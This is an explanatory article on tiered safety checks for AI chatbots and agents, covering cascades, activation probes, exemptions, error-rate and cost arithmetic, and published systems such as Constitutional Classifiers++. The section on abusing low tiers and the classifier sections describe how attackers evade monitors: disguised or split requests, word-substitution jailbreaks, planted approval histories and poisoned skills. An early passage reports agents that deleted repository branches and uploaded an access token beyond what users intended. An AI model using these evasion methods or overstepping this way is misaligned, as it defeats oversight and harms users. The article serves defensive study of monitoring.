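# Tiered safety checks for AI outputs and agent actions, and whether low-risk exemptions can be gamed

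## Why safety checks come in tiers

A tiered safety check scrutinizes each piece of work in proportion to the damage it could do. Work that looks harmless gets a quick check or none, while work that could do serious damage goes through slower, more expensive checks. The most expensive is usually review by a person, who reads the case and decides. Each level of scrutiny, from no check to human review, is called a tier. In artificial intelligence, the work comes from language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models answer far more requests than any staff could read.

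Computer security and banking used tiered checks before AI developers did. In security, they grew out of intrusion detection, the automatic search of a system's logs for signs of a break-in. That field was about nineteen years old when Axelsson (1999) wrote *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. In payments, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) lets banks skip an identity check depending on the payment's risk, amount and recurrence. AI developers followed in 2025 and 2026. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, put a separate monitor for biological and chemical threats on its o3 and o4-mini models in April 2025, as Gülen (2025) reported in *OpenAI adds threat filter to its smartest models*. By January 2026, both Anthropic, the maker of Claude, and Google DeepMind had published designs in which a check that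 uses little compute selects the requests for one that uses more.

### Outputs and actions

An output is text, code or an image that a model produces. An action is something that an agent (a model with access to tools) does on a computer, such as running a command, changing a file, sending a message or making a payment. A dangerous output usually does damage only after a person acts on it, while a dangerous action can do damage immediately, even if nobody intended it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes cases from the company's incident log: one agent deleted branches of a remote code repository after misreading an instruction, another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and another attempted changes to a live database. In each case, the agent was trying to help but went further than the user intended.

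A check on outputs looks mostly for misuse by the person asking, while a check on actions must also catch an agent that oversteps on its own. Timing also matters more for actions. Anthropic's classifier evaluates an action before the agent carries it out. OpenAI's monitor for misbehaviour by its GPT-6 Astra model runs alongside the agent and can pause the conversation, but the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that harmful actions can occur before the monitor intervenes.

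### From cheap checks to costly ones

Fixed rules take almost no computation to apply. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can use certain listed tools without further checks because they cannot change anything, such as tools for reading a file or searching for a word. But a rule covers only what its author foresaw, and Anthropic admits of its own list of risky permissions that "any list will inevitably be incomplete".

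The next tier is small classifiers, programs that sort cases into classes, here harmful and harmless. The kind in use that needs the least computation is the probe, which takes as input the model's internal activations (the numbers a model computes while it processes text) instead of the text itself. The model has to compute those numbers anyway, so the only extra computation is running the probe. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to spot requests for help with cyberattacks. Their best probes performed about as well as a language model doing the same job, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. However, probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, and even the improved designs did little against attackers who adapted to them.

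A second language model can read the whole exchange and judge it. It handles unfamiliar material better, but Kramár and colleagues note that a monitor as capable as the model it watches could double the cost of the service. The cost rises further if the monitor writes out reasoning steps before it gives a verdict, because it has to generate that extra text.

This ordering by compute has exceptions. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Claude assess each conversation immediately after answering. The conversation is still in the model's working memory, so a strong model can give a short verdict with little extra compute. At a 1% false alarm rate, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Because that classifier also makes errors, these percentages do not measure the share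 of all harmful conversations that the method catches.

Investigations are the tier above single verdicts. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes an internal system that moves from probes to a model-based reviewer, then an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally a human response. The investigative agent can reconstruct a sequence of events and run code in an isolated environment to examine the evidence, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions*. People are the slowest check and the hardest to scale, and their attention fades. Claude Code users, for example, approve 93% of permission requests.

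### Harm, misses and false alarms

To decide which work needs the most intensive checks, a developer needs some estimate of expected harm, which is the probability of damage multiplied by its size. Suppose a €20 payment has a 1% chance of being fraudulent and a €20,000 payment has a 0.1% chance. The expected loss is 20 cents on the small payment and €20 on the large one, so the large payment should get far more attention even though it is a tenth as likely to be fraudulent.

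Two error rates describe how well a check works. The miss rate (or false-negative rate) is the share of harmful cases it lets through, and the false-alarm rate (or false-positive rate) is the share of harmless cases it flags or blocks. A developer could eliminate misses by blocking everything, or eliminate false alarms by never flagging or blocking anything, but in practice chooses a threshold in between.

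For a monitor that runs continuously, *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines the false-alarm risk as

R(λ) = P(s_t < λ at some step t, given that the whole sequence is safe),

where s_t is the safety score at step t and λ is the threshold below which the monitor raises an alarm. A higher λ brings more false alarms. So does a longer task, because one low score anywhere is enough. If each step of a harmless task had an independent 0.1% chance of setting off the alarm, a task of a hundred steps would set it off nearly 10% of the time. An error rate that looks negligible for a chatbot's single answer can be a real nuisance for an agent.

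### The arithmetic of rare harm

Suppose ten out of a million requests are harmful, and a check catches all ten but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. It raises about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in a thousand is real. If a person spends five minutes on each alarm, the review takes more than 800 hours. If the system blocks everything it flags, it refuses about 10,000 harmless requests.

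The general formula is Bayes' theorem. If p is the share of requests that are harmful, d the share of harmful ones that the check catches, and f the false-alarm rate, then

P(harmful, given an alarm) = p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f).

When p is tiny, the share of alarms that are real depends almost entirely on f. Overlooking this is the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson used the example of a small computer installation with a million log records and two intrusions a day, each intrusion leaving traces in ten records. With a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 and perfect detection, about two thirds of the alarms would be real. Cutting detection to 70% lowered that only to 58%. But at a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand, only 2% of alarms would be real even with perfect detection, and he thought nobody would bother to react to them. Axelsson acknowledged that his inputs were assumptions, but the problem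 has persisted. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, put the false-alarm rate of most machine-learning detectors at around one in a hundred, with rare exceptions near one in a thousand.

How much this hurts AI monitoring depends on how common harm is, and assumptions about that differ widely. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of whether models can predict misconduct, assumes that 8% of cases are bad. It counts a monitor as informative if the monitor misses at most a quarter of the bad cases and at least 70% of its alarms are correct. A monitor that just meets both conditions has a false-alarm rate of about 2.8%. On the million requests above, the same monitor would catch seven or eight of the ten harmful ones and raise about 28,000 false alarms.

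Snowflake, a data company, tested a detector of dangerous agent activity on its own internal records. Snowflake's *Beyond the Prompt* reports the results of reviewing 610 sessions that the detector had flagged. Reviewers confirmed 21 as real detections, found 561 to be authorised engineering and security work, and left 28 open, so most of their time went to authorised work. The figures are the vendor's own, and a review of flagged sessions cannot show how many dangerous ones the detector missed.

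Safety checks also add computing costs. Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, a set of filters against requests for help with weapons of mass destruction, checked all traffic with the same level of effort. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, they raised computing costs by 23.7% and caused the refusal of an extra 0.38% of harmless queries, or 3,800 in every million. Some developers accept the added computing cost where they judge the stakes high enough. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), for example, describes monitoring all tool-using work that GPT-6 Astra does outside the company, "with significant compute cost".

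### Cascades and exemptions

Tiered checking can save resources in two ways, which are often conflated. In a cascade, a check that uses few resources runs on everything and passes only suspicious cases to a more intensive one. An exemption is a rule that lets a class of requests, actions or users skip a check that would otherwise apply.

Kramár and colleagues trace cascades in machine learning back to work by Viola and Jones in 2001. The saving is easy to see in the running example. Let the cheap check cost a hundredth of the expensive one and flag 10,010 of the million requests. Running the cheap check on everything costs as much as 10,000 expensive checks, and the flagged cases add 10,010 more, so the total is about a fiftieth of the cost of examining everything closely. If the expensive check also has a 1% false-alarm rate, and if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the cheap one, about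 100 false alarms remain out of 10,000. (The second condition is generous. A harmless request that confuses one classifier may well confuse another.)

The escalation rate is the share of cases that the low-compute first check sends to the second. A developer can set it fairly high because, as *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) explains, a false alarm at the first stage only triggers a second check, and the user is refused only if the second stage agrees. In one version of the paper's system, about 10% of traffic went to the second stage. The drawback of a cascade is that harmful cases missed by the first check never reach the better one. If each stage catches 90% of the harmful cases that reach it, the two together catch 81%.

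Exempting a class of actions from a check means the check misses every harmful action in that class, and improving the classifier doesn't change that. Safety within the class depends entirely on the rule that defines it. Claude Code's auto mode combines exemptions with a two-stage cascade. Reading files and editing files inside the user's own project are exempt from the classifier, while shell commands, web requests and most other actions go through the cascade. The exemption for reading is defensible because reading changes nothing, and the one for project edits because the user can inspect them through version control. Both arguments depend on how much damage is possible, and they hold whether or not the agent means well.

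An exemption from one check can leave others in place. A European bank that skips strong customer authentication, the requirement to confirm a payer's identity with two independent factors, must still monitor its transactions for fraud. Skipping a check can also mean more scrutiny. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI sends the activity of its most advanced training runs straight to the model-based reviewer, skipping the probes.

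### Three ways to abuse a low tier

Anyone who wants to do harm has a reason to get into a low tier, and can do so in three ways. The first is to make a single harmful request look harmless, as when a thief with a stolen card buys the sort of thing its owner usually buys. The second is to split a harmful task, or a large sum, into parts that each pass as low-stakes, as when someone empties an account through a series of small payments. The third is to obtain the status of a trusted user or payee. For example, a fraudster might persuade an account holder to add him to the list of recipients the bank no longer asks the holder to confirm.

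The threat model in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra system card includes reusable jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), fragmented workflows and compromised trusted identities. The card warns that a user can combine individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts, products and tools.

These attacks need different remedies. A better classifier helps against disguised requests if they reach it, which can happen in a cascade but not under an exemption. It may not help when a harmful task is split across several requests, because each request can be harmless on its own, so the check has to cover them together. A request from a stolen account can be worded identically to one the rightful owner was entitled to make, so the check has to establish who is asking.

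## Estimating the stakes of an output or an action

### When a check pays

A check is worth running if, on average, it prevents more harm than it costs. Let p be the probability that a request or action is harmful, H the size of the harm in dollars, r the share of harmful cases that the check catches, c the cost of running it, f its false-alarm rate, and B the cost of wrongly blocking something harmless. Without the check, the expected loss is p·H. With the check, the developer pays c every time, still suffers the harm that the check misses, and loses B at each wrong block:

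c + p·(1 − r)·H + (1 − p)·f·B.

This is less than p·H exactly when

p·r·H > c + (1 − p)·f·B.

If p = 1 in 100,000, H = $1 million and r = 0.8, the left side is $8, so the developer should spend at most $8 per case on the check and its mistakes together. If a model check costs 2 cents and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless cases, at $5 each, the right side is about 7 cents, and the check prevents expected harm worth more than a hundred times its cost. If a person does the review instead, with the same error rates, and the five minutes it takes cost $5, the right side rises to $5.05. The review is still worth doing, but it would not be if the reviewer's time cost $10 per case.

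The conclusion about the model check is safer than the one about human review. The model check would be worthwhile even if only one case in 11 million were harmful, whereas human review stops being worthwhile at about one in 160,000. Overestimating p by a factor of two can therefore make human review look worthwhile when it isn't, while the model check would still be worthwhile if p were overestimated a hundredfold.

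The value of a check also depends on the results of earlier checks, which is the economic argument for tiers. About one in 500,000 of the cases that pass the model check is harmful. Having a person review these passed cases would cost $5.05 per case and prevent $1.60 of harm, even if the person spots harms the model missed as reliably as any others. Among the cases the model flags, about one in 1,250 is harmful, and human review prevents about $640 of harm per case compared with letting them through.

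Wrong blocks can cost more than running the check. With the numbers above, the 2-cent check no longer saves money once a wrong block costs about $800. A refused chatbot answer rarely costs that much, but stopping an agent halfway through a long job might.

### What goes into the estimate

Nobody knows p or H for a single request, so developers estimate them from features that tend to correlate with them. H depends largely on severity, which is how bad the damage would be to one person or system, and reach, which is how many it would affect. Reversibility lowers H. For example, a mistaken transfer between someone's own accounts takes a minute to undo, but money sent to a stranger may be impossible to recover.

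The same command can be trivial or disastrous depending on how sensitive its target is. To test for this, Yang (2026) built paired cases for *AgentTrust*, a system that screens agents' tool calls. For example, the system should allow a command that deletes a folder of downloaded software packages, since anyone can download them again, but not the same command aimed at the whole file system.

Whether the user authorised the action mostly affects p. Emptying a bank account is ordinary if the owner is closing it and theft if a stranger does it. Authorisation is also easy to fake. *SAFEHARNESS* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a defence for agents against several attacks, including one that planted a false conversation history in which the user had already approved dangerous operations. For an agent with persistent memory, this attack led to unsafe behaviour in 56% of cases even with the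 defence switched on. *ClawSentry* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) accepts a session's permissions only through channels the operator controls, so text the agent reads cannot widen them.

### From features to tiers

SafeHarness, ClawSentry and AgentTrust each use features like these to choose a tier. All three are research systems tested on benchmark tasks, not on the traffic of a deployed product.

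SafeHarness has the simplest design. Fixed rules give each proposed tool call a score between 0 and 1, based on the tool, its arguments and the files it would touch. Deleting a database, for example, scores 0.95. The system allows calls scoring below 0.3 and blocks those scoring 0.7 or more. For scores in between, a language model reads the call in context and classifies it as safe, uncertain or unsafe. If the classification is uncertain, the system uses a further prompt to check whether the call came from the user's intent or from a planted instruction.

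The checking rule shows why two thresholds make sense. Blocking a case without checking it costs (1 − p)·B, so above some probability of harm, blocking outright is cheaper than running a check that may miss the harm. Suppose the harm is $10,000, a wrong block costs $50, and the check is the 2-cent one above. The cheapest choice is to let a case through if the probability of harm is below about 1 in 15,000, check it between there and 1 in 41, and block it above that. Both thresholds are far below 0.3. However, SafeHarness's score isn't a probability, and Lin and colleagues present 0.3 and 0.7 as configuration settings, not as the result of a cost calculation.

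Their experiments used 200 tasks with simulated tools, run once without an attack and once under each of five kinds of attack. With a standard single agent, unsafe behaviour fell from 51% to 29%, leaving out tasks where the agent produced nothing meaningful. Task completion barely changed. When a second agent criticised the first one's proposals, completion fell from 86.5% to 77.9%. Lin and colleagues attribute the drop to unsafe work that the system blocked, and the share of attacked tasks completed safely did rise, from 48% to 59%. But completion also fell by 12 points in the runs without any attack. (Many of those tasks are ones that the agent ought to refuse anyway, so not all of that loss need be useful work.)

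*HASTE* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested SafeHarness on tasks from the same benchmark with four other models and found a much weaker effect. The average attack success rate fell only from 51.4% to 49.1%. *HASTE* proposes a competing method and used a different set-up, so this doesn't refute the original result, but it suggests that the improvement may not carry over to other models or set-ups.

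ClawSentry rates six things: the danger of the tool (D1), the sensitivity of the target (D2), the danger of the command (D3), recent risky activity in the session (D4, a simple form of memory), how far to distrust the agent and its workspace (D5), and signs of a planted instruction (D6). In the high-security setting that Wang and colleagues used for their benchmarks, the score is

S = [0.40·max(D1, D2, D3) + 0.25·D4 + 0.15·D5] · (1 + 0.70·D6/3),

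with cut-offs of 0.50 for medium risk, 1.20 for high and 1.80 for critical. Taking the maximum of the first three ratings avoids counting the same danger three times, since a dangerous command on a sensitive file will often score high on all of them. If the highest of the three is 2 and everything else is 0, the score is 0.80, or medium. Strong signs of a planted instruction (D6 = 3) raise it to 1.36, or high. If the bracket is zero, those signs change nothing, because the action has no capacity for harm to begin with.

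Fixed rules can override the score. A powerful tool aimed at stored passwords counts as critical immediately, while reading an ordinary project file normally counts as low risk. The score also helps decide which actions a language model should review. In a test covering 8,310 events, ClawSentry made 1,150 model reviews, equal to 13.8% of the events.

Wang and colleagues tested ClawSentry against poisoned skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. Across five combinations of agent and model, attacks succeeded in 9% to 15% of cases, compared with 34% to 50% without protection. The unprotected figures come from the benchmark's own paper, and eight of that paper's ten authors also worked on ClawSentry. None of the attacks was designed with ClawSentry in mind, so the results are weak evidence of how it would perform against an attacker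 who knows the rules. The results also don't isolate the effect of the score. Wang and colleagues found that attacks succeeded more often when they removed either the review of new skills or the memory of blocked actions, but they report no such test for the six ratings.

AgentTrust relies mainly on 170 rules, each with its own risk level and verdict. It uses a language model only when the rules give an ambiguous answer. The model then considers five dimensions: data exposure, system impact, credential risk, scope creep (doing more than the task required) and reversibility. AgentTrust is the only one of the three systems that rates reversibility separately.

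On 300 scenarios that Yang wrote and labelled, AgentTrust's rules gave the right verdict 95.0% of the time but the right risk level only 73.7%. Verdict accuracy matters most unless the risk level decides how much scrutiny an action gets, in which case an error rate of about one in four is high. Yang also reports 96.7% correct verdicts on 630 further scenarios, but added rules after seeing where the system failed on them, so this figure doesn't show how it would handle unfamiliar actions.

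### Asking a model, or reading its activations

All three systems rely on a language model's judgement when fixed rules don't settle a case. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models recognise risk, using 328 records of agents doing something risky, each presented in two forms. The models recognised the risk more than 98% of the time when they read a short abstract description, such as an agent deleting files without checking whether they mattered, but 78.2% of the time on average when they read the full record of instructions, tool calls and results.

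Every case in the test was risky, so a model that always answered "yes" would have got full marks. The experiment therefore measures the catch rate, not false alarms. The models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may do better. Still, the gap suggests that summarising an action in general terms before rating it could help. Tang and colleagues built a checker along these lines that reviewed each proposed action and sent back criticism. With GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the share of cases handled safely rose from 9% to 72%. Simply telling the agent to be careful raised it to 54%.

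A probe trained to estimate stakes directly needs less computation. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie et al., 2025) trained probes on synthetic conversations that a language model had written to be either high-stakes or low-stakes, where high-stakes means the text suggests the interaction could lead to significant harm. It then tested the probes on more realistic material from other sources. They did about as well as medium-sized language models given instructions or extra training for the task, and used roughly a millionth of the computation.

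A conversation can be high-stakes without any bad intent. For example, a nurse may be checking a drug dose, and blocking that conversation could do harm. So a probe for high stakes is better suited to choosing which conversations to examine more closely, for instance as the first stage of a cascade, than to choosing which to refuse. It can also detect only the stakes that the text suggests, so a serious matter can look routine if the request leaves out what the answer is for.

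### When a risk matrix gets the order wrong

Many organisations estimate stakes with a risk matrix, a grid with probability bands along one side and severity bands along the other. Each cell has a rating such as low, medium or high. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that such a grid can rate a smaller risk above a larger one.

Suppose a risk matrix has probability bands of under 1%, 1% to 10%, and over 10%, and loss bands of under $1,000, $1,000 to $100,000, and over $100,000. A 9% chance of losing $90,000 falls in the middle band for both. An 11% chance of losing $1,100 falls in the middle band for loss but the top band for probability. The matrix therefore rates the second risk higher, although the first has an expected loss of $8,100, about 67 times the second's $121.

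The problem is worst when severe harms are rare and mild ones common, which is the usual pattern in AI use and elsewhere. Cox called matrices "worse than useless" in some cases of this kind. For example, suppose probability and severity each run from 0 to 1, count as high above 0.5, and always add up to 0.75. Risks that are low on both scales then have a product between 0.125 and 0.141, while risks that are high on one scale have a product below 0.125. Every risk with the lowest rating is therefore larger than every risk with a higher one, so the matrix ranks them less accurately than chance would.

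The top band also has no upper limit, so a loss of $200,000 and a loss of $200 million count as equally severe in the matrix above. AgentTrust's five risk levels and SafeHarness's five classes of tool can hide differences in the same way, though neither system uses a matrix.

A better method is to estimate both quantities to the nearest power of ten and add the exponents. If each band covers a factor of ten, two risks whose totals differ by two or more are always ranked correctly. If the totals differ by one, the lower-ranked risk can be larger, but by less than a factor of ten. This works only if the estimates fall in the right bands, which is hardest to ensure for rare events.

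### Rare, very large harms

Suppose one action in a thousand causes a mishap costing $100, and one in ten million causes a loss of $1 billion. The mishaps add 10 cents to the expected harm of an action, and the disasters add $100. A log of a million actions has about a 90% chance of containing no disasters. A developer who estimated the expected harm from such a log would get about 10 cents per action, when the true figure is about $100.

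Even after a million independent actions without a disaster, the probability of one could still be as high as about three in a million per action, at the usual 95% confidence level. If a disaster could cause a loss of $1 billion, the expected harm per action is between zero and about $3,000. Under the checking rule, that range could justify anything from no check to hours of human review.

Theoretical estimates have a similar weakness. Suppose an analysis puts the probability of disaster at one in a billion, but there is a 1% chance that the analysis is wrong and the true figure is one in 100,000. The overall probability is then about one in ten million, a hundred times the original estimate, and almost all of it comes from the chance that the analysis is wrong.

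The rule itself can also change the probability. A shop might refund $50 purchases without review because only one claim in a thousand is fraudulent and a review costs $2. A review that catches 80% of fraud would save 4 cents per claim, so the exemption makes sense. If customers learn about the exemption and one claim in ten becomes fraudulent, the same review would save $4 per claim. The shop's original estimate was right only for customers who didn't know about the exemption.

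### The price of caution

The obvious response to an uncertain estimate is to choose the higher tier. The cost depends on whether that tier is a model check or human review. If 5% of a million requests are uncertain, running a 2-cent model check on those 50,000 costs $1,000. Sending them to people at $5 each costs $250,000 and takes more than 4,000 hours of work. A model check is therefore easy to justify for uncertain cases in most settings, but human review requires a real reason to think the stakes are high.

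AgentTrust flags an action for review if its language model is unavailable or the software fails. But if an action matches none of its rules or risk patterns, AgentTrust allows it unless the operator has changed that setting. This default is defensible for everyday commands, which are mostly harmless, but it also lets through dangerous actions that nobody foresaw.

When no person is available to review uncertain cases, a cautious system blocks them. Wang and colleagues ran their benchmarks this way, and in one test of 60 tasks with poisoned skills, the agent completed 19 without ClawSentry and 15 with it. They attribute the difference to excessive blocking, though four tasks is a small basis for an estimate. The drop was smaller on ordinary tasks with clean skills, where agents completed 100% without ClawSentry and 98.7% with it.

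The right amount of caution depends on how common harm is. Wang and colleagues had two language models review 48 poisoned and 53 clean skills. One caught all the poisoned skills and wrongly blocked four clean ones, while the other caught 43 and wrongly blocked three. Suppose a poisoned skill does $50,000 of damage and a wrong block costs $50. If both models cost the same to run, the stricter one is the better choice under the checking rule when more than about one skill in 5,500 is poisoned.

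## Two-stage screening of model outputs

The checking rule limits how much a developer should spend on each case. For chatbot answers, developers usually stay within that limit by using a cascade. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have all described cascades they built for their own models, and the same arithmetic applies to each.

### The arithmetic of a cascade

Suppose the first stage costs c1 per case, the second costs c2, and the first passes on a share e of all cases. The average cost per case is

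c1 + e·c2.

The escalation rate e equals p·r1 + (1 − p)·f1, where p is the share of cases that are harmful, r1 is the first stage's catch rate and f1 is its false-alarm rate. When harm is rare, e is almost equal to f1, so nearly all the cases the second stage reviews are harmless.

If the system refuses only what both stages flag, its overall catch rate is

r1·r2,

where r2 is the second stage's catch rate on the harmful cases that the first stage passes on. Since r2 can't be more than 1, the overall rate can't be more than r1. If the first stage catches 80% of harmful cases, one in five gets through even when the second stage is perfect.

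Testing the second stage on a general collection of harmful cases doesn't measure r2. Suppose each stage, tested alone, catches 90 out of 100 harmful cases. The cascade catches 90 if both stages miss the same ten cases, but only 80 if their misses don't overlap. Multiplying the two rates gives 81%, which is right only if the misses are independent.

If the second stage alone would wrongly refuse 0.1% of all harmless traffic, the cascade can't wrongly refuse more than that, however much the first stage flags. So it makes sense to set the first threshold loosely. If the first check costs a hundredth of a cent and the second costs one cent, the first stage costs $100 for a million requests. The second adds $100 if it receives 1% of them and $1,000 if it receives 10%, compared with $10,000 for checking everything. Suppose the looser setting raises the first stage's catch rate, r1, from 80% to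 98%, while the second stage's, r2, stays at 95%. The overall catch rate then rises from 76% to 93%. If ten of the million requests are harmful, the extra $900 catches 1.7 more on average, at about $530 each.

A cascade can even catch more than its own second stage would alone at the same refusal rate. To keep wrong refusals at 0.05%, a check that runs on everything needs a false-alarm rate of 0.05%. One that receives only 5% of the traffic can wrongly flag 1% of it, so its threshold can be looser. (The gain is smaller than it looks, because the harmless cases that reach the second stage tend to be the most suspicious-looking ones.)

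Even if the first stage is free, a cascade can reduce the cost by at most a factor of 1/e, unless the second stage gets cheaper. These formulas also apply to the two-stage classifier that screens agent actions in Claude Code.

### Constitutional Classifiers++, step by step

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++, published in January 2026, screens for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic built the final version to guard its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model.

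The first stage is a linear probe that runs on every exchange. For each token (a word or part of a word), the probe multiplies the activations from all of Claude's layers by learned weights and adds up the results. The sum is a logit, the logarithm of the odds that the exchange is harmful. A logit of 0 means even odds, and a logit of 4 means a probability of about 98%. On an open model with 27 billion parameters, such a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations.

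A single odd word can push the logit up for a moment, so the system uses a running average:

m_t = α·z_t + (1 − α)·m_(t−1),

where z_t is the logit at token t and α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly old values fade. The system has to store only one number between tokens, and it raises an alarm only when the signs of harm persist.

The probe is harder to train than to run because it must score every token, while its training labels apply to whole exchanges. If two exchanges share a harmless opening and one later turns dangerous, ordinary training would push the opening's score towards 50%, because half the examples containing it are labelled "harmful". Anthropic's engineers therefore weighted each token in proportion to exp(m_t/τ), where m_t is here a plain average over the last 16 tokens and τ controls how strongly the weighting favours high scores. This gives a harmless opening almost no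 influence on training but penalises a confident false alarm heavily, which suits a system in which one alarm can cut off the rest of an answer.

When the running average passes a threshold, the system escalates the exchange to a version of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, with extra training for this task. On live traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges. The final score combines both stages:

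z_final = 0.55·z_probe + 0.45·z_classifier.

Suppose the probe gives 4 and the classifier gives −2 (a 12% probability of harm). The combined score is 1.3, or about 79%, so a system that blocks above 0 would block the answer, even though the classifier alone would have allowed it. Combining the scores helps because the two make different mistakes. In tests on recorded attacks, the probe's scores correlated less with the Haiku classifier's scores than two language-model classifiers' scores did with each other. If the system blocked an answer only when each stage flagged it on its own, those differences would cause it to miss more harmful answers.

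### Judging the answer with the conversation

The original Constitutional Classifiers judged prompts and answers separately, and attackers learned to exploit this. In one type of attack, the user asks the model to replace revealing words with innocent ones. For example, if the model wrote "leaflets" in place of "banknotes", the answer on its own would look like advice about leaflets. In another, the user splits a request into harmless-looking pieces, scatters them through a long document, and has the model put them together. In both cases, the answer's meaning becomes clear when it is read with the prompt.

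Constitutional Classifiers++ evaluates the answer together with the conversation that led to it. Anthropic reports that this change alone cut successful attacks by more than half but increased the computation the classifiers needed by 50%. The cascade was a way to bring that computation back down.

Disguising a request can also make the model's answers worse. Some of these attacks cut Claude's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions, from 74% to as low as 32%. But the loss varied, and Anthropic expects that attackers could find other attacks that weaken the model less.

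### What the savings are relative to

Anthropic compared four versions of the system. It measured their compute use relative to its own rebuild of the original classifiers, and it defined high-risk vulnerabilities as attack strategies that work on most questions in a test set.

| Version | Computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Share of live queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
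| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Cascade with a small language model first | 27.8 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Final cascade with a probe first | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

Anthropic reports a roughly 40-fold reduction in compute relative to the single exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of the four. The reduction is about 29-fold relative to the separate classifiers and about eightfold relative to the earlier cascade. Replacing the first-stage small language model with a probe reduces c1 almost to zero.

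The 5.5% escalation rate explains only part of the 40-fold reduction in computing, since on its own it would give a reduction of about 18-fold (1/0.055). If the escalated exchanges were of typical length, the second stage must also have used less than half as much computing per exchange as the baseline classifier. Anthropic puts the added computing at about 1% of what it takes to run Claude Opus 4.0 itself, compared with 23.7% for the original system.

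The refusal rate comes from a month-long shadow deployment, in which a system normally scores live traffic without acting on it. Out of every million queries, the probe escalated about 55,000 and the full system would have refused about 500, so more than 99% of escalated queries would have passed.

Anthropic compares the final version's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% it reported for the original classifiers, a drop of 87%. But the rebuilt original refused only 0.073% of live queries, and compared with that, the drop is about a third. The two middle versions refused slightly fewer queries than the final one. Anthropic measured the four versions at different times, so small differences may reflect changes in what users were asking. The evidence for a large reduction in compute is much stronger than the evidence for a large drop in refusals.

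### What 1,700 hours of attacks found

Anthropic offered red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak. A universal jailbreak is a single strategy that gets detailed answers to many prohibited questions. The test had eight questions, and an answer counted if it was at least half as detailed as one from an unguarded model. Over an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, nobody found a strategy that worked on all eight. One strategy, which took 30 hours to find, worked on more than five questions, and Anthropic counts that as a high-risk vulnerability.

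The final system's rate of 0.005 per thousand attempts is the lowest of the four versions in the table, but it rests on one vulnerability found in 198,000 attempts. If the system were exactly as vulnerable as the earlier cascade, that many attempts would still turn up one vulnerability or none about 48% of the time. If it were as vulnerable as the original classifiers, the chance would be about 12%. These figures treat attempts as independent and the earlier rates as exact, which makes the comparison look more certain than it is, since the earlier rates also rest on small counts. Anthropic also gave the later red-teamers sample questions and marking guides, which should have made them more effective. The results suggest that the final system is more robust than the original, but they can't show that it is more robust than the earlier cascade.

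The figures also don't measure the miss rate, because they are the number of successful strategies divided by all attempts, including failed experiments. An attacker can reuse a strategy once it works. The system could therefore stop almost everyone who doesn't know the one successful strategy and still fail on at least six of the eight questions for anyone who does.

Replaying about 7,000 recorded exchanges from red-teamers comes closer to measuring the miss rate. With the threshold set to flag 0.1% of a public collection of ordinary chats, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the probe alone, and fewer succeeded when the probe was combined with the Haiku classifier. Recorded attacks can't adapt to a new defence, so determined attackers would probably succeed more often. Anthropic's engineers also found that bugs in the surrounding software could act as jailbreaks, which testing the classifiers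 alone would not reveal.

### Google's probes for Gemini

The cyberattack probes that Kramár and colleagues built for Gemini check prompts but not answers. Long prompts were hard to check because a simple probe averages its score over the whole prompt, so a harmful 20-token request in a 900,000-token prompt gets about 0.002% of the weight. In tests, such a probe missed 99% of the attacks in long prompts.

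The probe selected for further tests takes a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and uses the highest average. It missed only 3% of the attacks in long prompts. Because the probe uses the maximum, a longer text gives it more chances to raise a false alarm, but it flagged only 1.2% of ordinary long prompts. One of the other designs missed none of the long-prompt attacks but flagged 44% of ordinary long prompts, so using it as a first stage could cut computing on those prompts by a factor of about 2.3 at most.

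Training a different probe on long prompts directly gave similar overall accuracy, but it cost 22 times as much.

Kramár and colleagues compared the selected probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that they prompted to do the same job:

| Test material | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacks caught** | | |
| Short prompts | 91.4% | 91.4% |
| Long prompts | 97.0% | 93.9% |
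| Conversations that turn harmful over several turns | 73.8% | 86.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 97.6% | 91.3% |
| Attacks that a language model rewrote as stories | 57.5% | 79.4% |
| **Harmless material flagged** | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary long prompts | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Short questions about security | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Conversations about security | 11.5% | 19.7% |

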